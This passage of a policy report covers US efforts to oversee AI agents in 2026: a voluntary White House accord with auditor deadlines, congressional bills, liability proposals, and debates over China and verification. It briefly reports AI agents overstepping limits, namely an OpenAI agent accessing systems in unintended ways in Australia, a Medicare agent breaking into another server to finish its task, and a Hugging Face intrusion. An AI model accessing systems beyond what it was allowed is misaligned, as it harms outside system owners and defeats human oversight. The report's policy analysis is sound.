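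- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The first layer includes keeping models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. Unlike SB 53, the accord sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it covers small incidents as well as catastrophes.

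The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal requirement, though it mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Sacks, now advising Trump, praised the companies for taking responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out these deadlines.

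| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Have an independent board committee review compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

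This improves on the promises that seven companies made to President Biden in July 2023. Those promises included outside oversight but did not specify who would carry it out or hold the companies to account, according to Fortune (2023). Anyone can check on 1 January whether each company has named an auditor.

The quality of the audits will be harder to check. The companies choose and pay their auditors, and the audits have no completion deadline. The companies also have to hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Those standards are internal, so an auditor could confirm that a company meets its own rules without judging whether the rules are adequate. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits the companies only to "aim to" hold the board review meeting by the end of January.

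### Who can enforce what

| Rule or promise | Who can enforce it | How |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Civil penalties |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | Civil penalties |
| White House accord | No one in court | Publicity, or the threat of a law |
| Federal review of new models | No one, since taking part is voluntary | None |
| Export controls | The US Commerce Department | Orders to restrict access, with penalties for disobeying |

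The task force has political weight. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that deceive consumers, but a company that admits it has missed a deadline has not deceived them.

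State law could make the accord somewhat stronger. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company said its controls against hacking worked when it knew they did not, California's attorney general might have a case, even though the company's promise to install the controls was voluntary. A federal override of SB 53 would remove this check as well.

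The federal government can act firmly on AI. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access. That was quicker and harsher than anything in SB 1047. However, export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, and they are poorly suited to deciding how closely an American company should supervise its agents. The center adds that the administration completed its voluntary review framework in August but kept it secret, so outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers test.

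### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed very different ways to control agents. Senator Mark Warner would create a register, a bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would produce technical standards, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban some systems.

| Bill | Mechanism | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (Warner) | A federal register of trusted agents, which would owe their users duties like those of a financial adviser | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
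| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | National standards for finding, identifying, monitoring and cutting off agents on a network | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced development | Introduced in September 2026 |

Warner's draft, described in CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, addresses agents that act against their users' interests. A duty of loyalty would forbid a shopping agent to recommend a washing machine because the manufacturer pays its developer a commission, much as it forbids a financial adviser to recommend a bad fund for the fee. The duty would not protect outsiders, though. An agent can serve its user loyally and still break into someone else's server to finish the job. The Medicare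 agent, for example, was working on the question it had been given.

The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would help the owner of that server. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards, guidelines and best practices. A hospital, for example, could use them to find every agent on its network, learn who built each one and cut off its access. Employees may have installed some of these agents without telling anyone, and others come with suppliers' software. Gottheimer compares the bill to requiring a driver's licence, but organisations can usually ignore NIST standards unless another law or a contract makes them compulsory. A malicious agent would also have a strong reason to hide its identity.

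Only the Sanders–Casar bill would stop developers from building certain systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) argues that the bill's list of precursor traits would catch existing models. This is a serious drafting problem because developers could more easily design around a narrow definition, while a broad one would outlaw products that millions of people use. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Even that would be hard to police, because models already write much of the leading developers' code and a regulator would have to decide when help with research becomes self-improvement.

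None of these bills is close to becoming law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a New York Times report that dozens of AI safety proposals had stalled by late September, including a bipartisan bill on safety testing drafted in April. The chairman of the House committee responsible expected no vote before 2027. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

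### Who pays when an agent hacks

On 30 September, the day after the accord, a Senate subcommittee considered making developers pay for damage their systems cause, instead of specifying safeguards in advance. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, complained that AI executives admit their products are out of control and then deny responsibility. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, planned a bill with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents hack other systems.

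Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed letting victims of an agent's cyberattack sue its developer or deployer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. The act already lets some victims sue hackers, but its ban on unauthorised access requires intent, which is hard to show when nobody told the agent to break in. The Australian Criminal Code has the same difficulty. For serious injury or death, Ohm would impose strict liability, under which the victim has to prove only that the agent caused the harm, not that the company was careless.

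A made-up example shows why this could matter. A developer faces a 5 per cent chance of an incident that would do $100 million of damage. Monitoring would cost $3 million and lower the chance to 1 per cent, preventing $4 million of expected damage, so society gains from it. If victims must prove carelessness and succeed one time in four, the developer expects to pay $1.25 million without monitoring, which is less than the monitoring alone would cost. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $5 million without monitoring and $4 million with it, including the cost of monitoring. The developer then has a reason to monitor, and no official has to define good monitoring.

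Strict liability has weaknesses that the example leaves out. Victims have to know that an agent harmed them and which company's model it used. A small developer may go bankrupt before it pays, and American courts have little power over foreign developers of open-weight models. Ohm's version would not have applied to the Medicare or Hugging Face incidents, because nobody was hurt. Those incidents would fall under the proposed right to sue for hacking, but the losses may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

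Other witnesses wanted more information before harm occurs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest, asked Congress to make developers disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they devote to safety research. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, proposed "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees throughout development. These researchers could see much more than an auditor who arrives at the end and reads what the company provides.

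Hawley firmly rejected the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law. The request has a reasonable basis, because companies that agree to slow down together to escape the prisoner's dilemma may be committing the same offence as competitors that agree to raise prices. But an exemption could let the largest developers agree on standards that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. A law that imposed the same restraint on every company would avoid this problem, because the companies would not need an agreement.

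### What data centres add to the economy

Opponents of regulation argue that the economy now depends on AI. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent. In an economy of roughly $31 trillion, that is about $93 billion. This is small compared with what the companies spend, because most of their spending goes on imports such as chips. Including the effect of the stock market boom brings the gain to about 0.6 per cent. Furman describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large".

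These figures make it hard to argue that safety rules would wreck the economy. If a rule reduced data centre building by a tenth, and the effect on GDP shrank in proportion, the loss would be 0.03 per cent of GDP, or about $9 billion. Rules on autonomy might not reduce building at all, since an agent that asks for approval runs on the same computers as one that doesn't. The stock market is a bigger worry, because a law that frightened investors could quickly reverse part of the boom.

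Furman's estimate covers what AI has added so far, while supporters of rapid development are thinking of what it might add later. If agents do a large share of office work or speed up medical research, a one-year delay could cost far more than $93 billion. But a serious accident could also cost far more, and might lead to harsher rules than anything Congress is considering.

### The fear of falling behind China

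Lawler defended the Stop Rogue AI Act by saying it would not slow development. "We are not going to regulate ourselves into second place," he told reporters. The worry about falling behind has some basis, because by early December the strongest open-weight model, K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the best public closed models by only about three months. If American developers stopped for longer than that, a Chinese developer might overtake them.

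Most of the rules under discussion, however, would not halt AI development. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time. Even a compulsory 30-day review before release, about a third of the gap, would not delay progress by 30 days, because the developer could keep training its next model in the meantime. The objection is much stronger against a long pause in training, like the one Sanders and Casar propose.

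Kokotajlo told the Senate hearing that requiring American developers to put less effort into improving models could also slow Chinese developers. One likely reason is that Chinese developers learn from American models. Kornbluh writes that they have used tens of thousands of fake accounts to copy these models. Nobody has a good estimate of how much Chinese progress depends on American models.

### Koonin and Wolf on the limits of regulation

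Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former under secretary of energy, makes a more careful case against strict controls. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI, for example in hiring or medicine, but doubts that they can control the development of more capable models worldwide.

One reason is that limits on AI training are hard to verify. Inspectors can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a weapons programme needs enrichment plants and special materials that satellites and sensors can detect. Biological weapons are harder to find, but companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin argues that training an AI model leaves no distinctive trace. A data centre that trains a language model looks like one that forecasts the weather, and the finished model can be copied in seconds.

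National self-interest makes AI even harder to regulate. Governments signed several climate agreements, then missed their targets when the costs became clear. The temptation to cheat on an AI agreement would be greater because AI offers military power as well as wealth. Democracies would comply in public view, while a secretive government could promise to limit its AI development and continue anyway. Even in countries that kept their word, voters would not support strict limits for long, because AI also brings better diagnoses and larger harvests.

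Koonin's account of verification fits small models better than the most capable ones. He describes a model with 70 billion parameters trained on rented computers, whereas K3.1 Pro has forty times as many parameters. Computing on the scale Anthropic has ordered would also be very hard to hide. Governments could count chips and inspect the largest data centres, although they would struggle to tell what a given chip was calculating. Koonin is right that nobody can track the copies of a model once its developer has published the weights.

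He also warns that a developer could escape strict supervision by moving abroad, whereas a bank needs its charter and deposit insurance. Moving is possible in theory, but it would be very expensive for a company with American shareholders, staff and data centres, and the government could use export controls to stop it from taking its models along.

Koonin would require American developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to inspect in confidence. He also wants stronger defences against AI attacks, public money for research into how models work, and international agreements on a few narrow uses, such as weapons that kill without meaningful human control. His domestic proposal is in some ways stricter than SB 53, because officials could require a developer to fix problems before they became public crises.

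In The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, the economics columnist Martin Wolf proposes something like a disarmament treaty between the United States and China, though he expects the attempt to fail. He draws on the historian Niall Ferguson, who sees two arms races, one among a few companies and one between the two countries. Ferguson thinks the United States leaves its companies unregulated largely because of the race with China, so an agreement with China has to come first.

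Attempting something that will probably fail can make sense if success is valuable enough and failure does little harm. Koonin and Wolf differ mainly on the second condition. Koonin thinks a failed treaty would do serious harm by holding back the countries that obeyed it and leaving the others ahead. Wolf gives more weight to the danger of not trying. This dispute matters much less for the rules that California and New York have adopted, because a duty to publish a safety plan imposes little burden even if China does nothing similar.

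### Voters and the president

Koonin and Wolf may both underestimate how quickly politics can change. On 3 November voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). In a New York Times poll that Parekh cites, 61 per cent of likely voters opposed building data centres.

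These votes are weak evidence of support for regulating agents. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and someone who votes against a data center may have no opinion on whether an agent should ask before sending an email. Koonin had noted in June that the public was resisting energy use and particular applications rather than frontier development. Still, politicians have learned that they can oppose AI companies and win. Local bans also restrict computing power, which no federal law does, though companies can build elsewhere.

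Trump has also become more willing to admit the risk from AI and to ask companies for promises, but no more willing to accept a law that binds them. In mid-September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Within three weeks he had signed the accord and announced the task force, and in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

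### Rules that take effect when regulators miss a deadline

Kornbluh thinks the usual American method of regulation is too slow for AI. Congress passes a broad law and leaves an expert agency to fill in the details over several years. The Supreme Court has weakened that method by letting the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies and by telling judges not to defer to agencies' reading of the law. The government's AI testing centre is also short of money, with about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs.

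Kornbluh proposes putting specific duties and firm deadlines in the law itself, with default rules that apply if the agency is late. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984. It banned companies from burying untreated waste after set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards by then, so companies that might otherwise have welcomed delay needed the agency to finish.

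Congress could give NIST six months to write standards for human oversight of AI agents, the same period Senator Mark Kelly proposes for standards on AI hazards. If NIST missed the deadline, a simple default would apply, such as a ban on agents taking irreversible actions without a person's approval. The EU instead postponed the duties that depended on its standards when the standards were late, so companies that disliked the rules gained from the delay.

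If the default is too mild, companies will happily let the deadline pass. If it is so strict that ordinary office agents stop working, Congress will come under pressure to suspend it, and in the meantime approval requests that nobody reads would add little safety. Kornbluh would therefore also let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules, and would give the agency its own source of funding so that a hostile president or Congress could not quietly cut off its money.

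A bill by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use, make developers liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries, and let states set stricter rules. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Representative Ted Lieu could not find enough support for a bill requiring an off switch, but by the end of November he had a Republican partner, Nathaniel Moran. Either bill would enact nationwide part of what California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.
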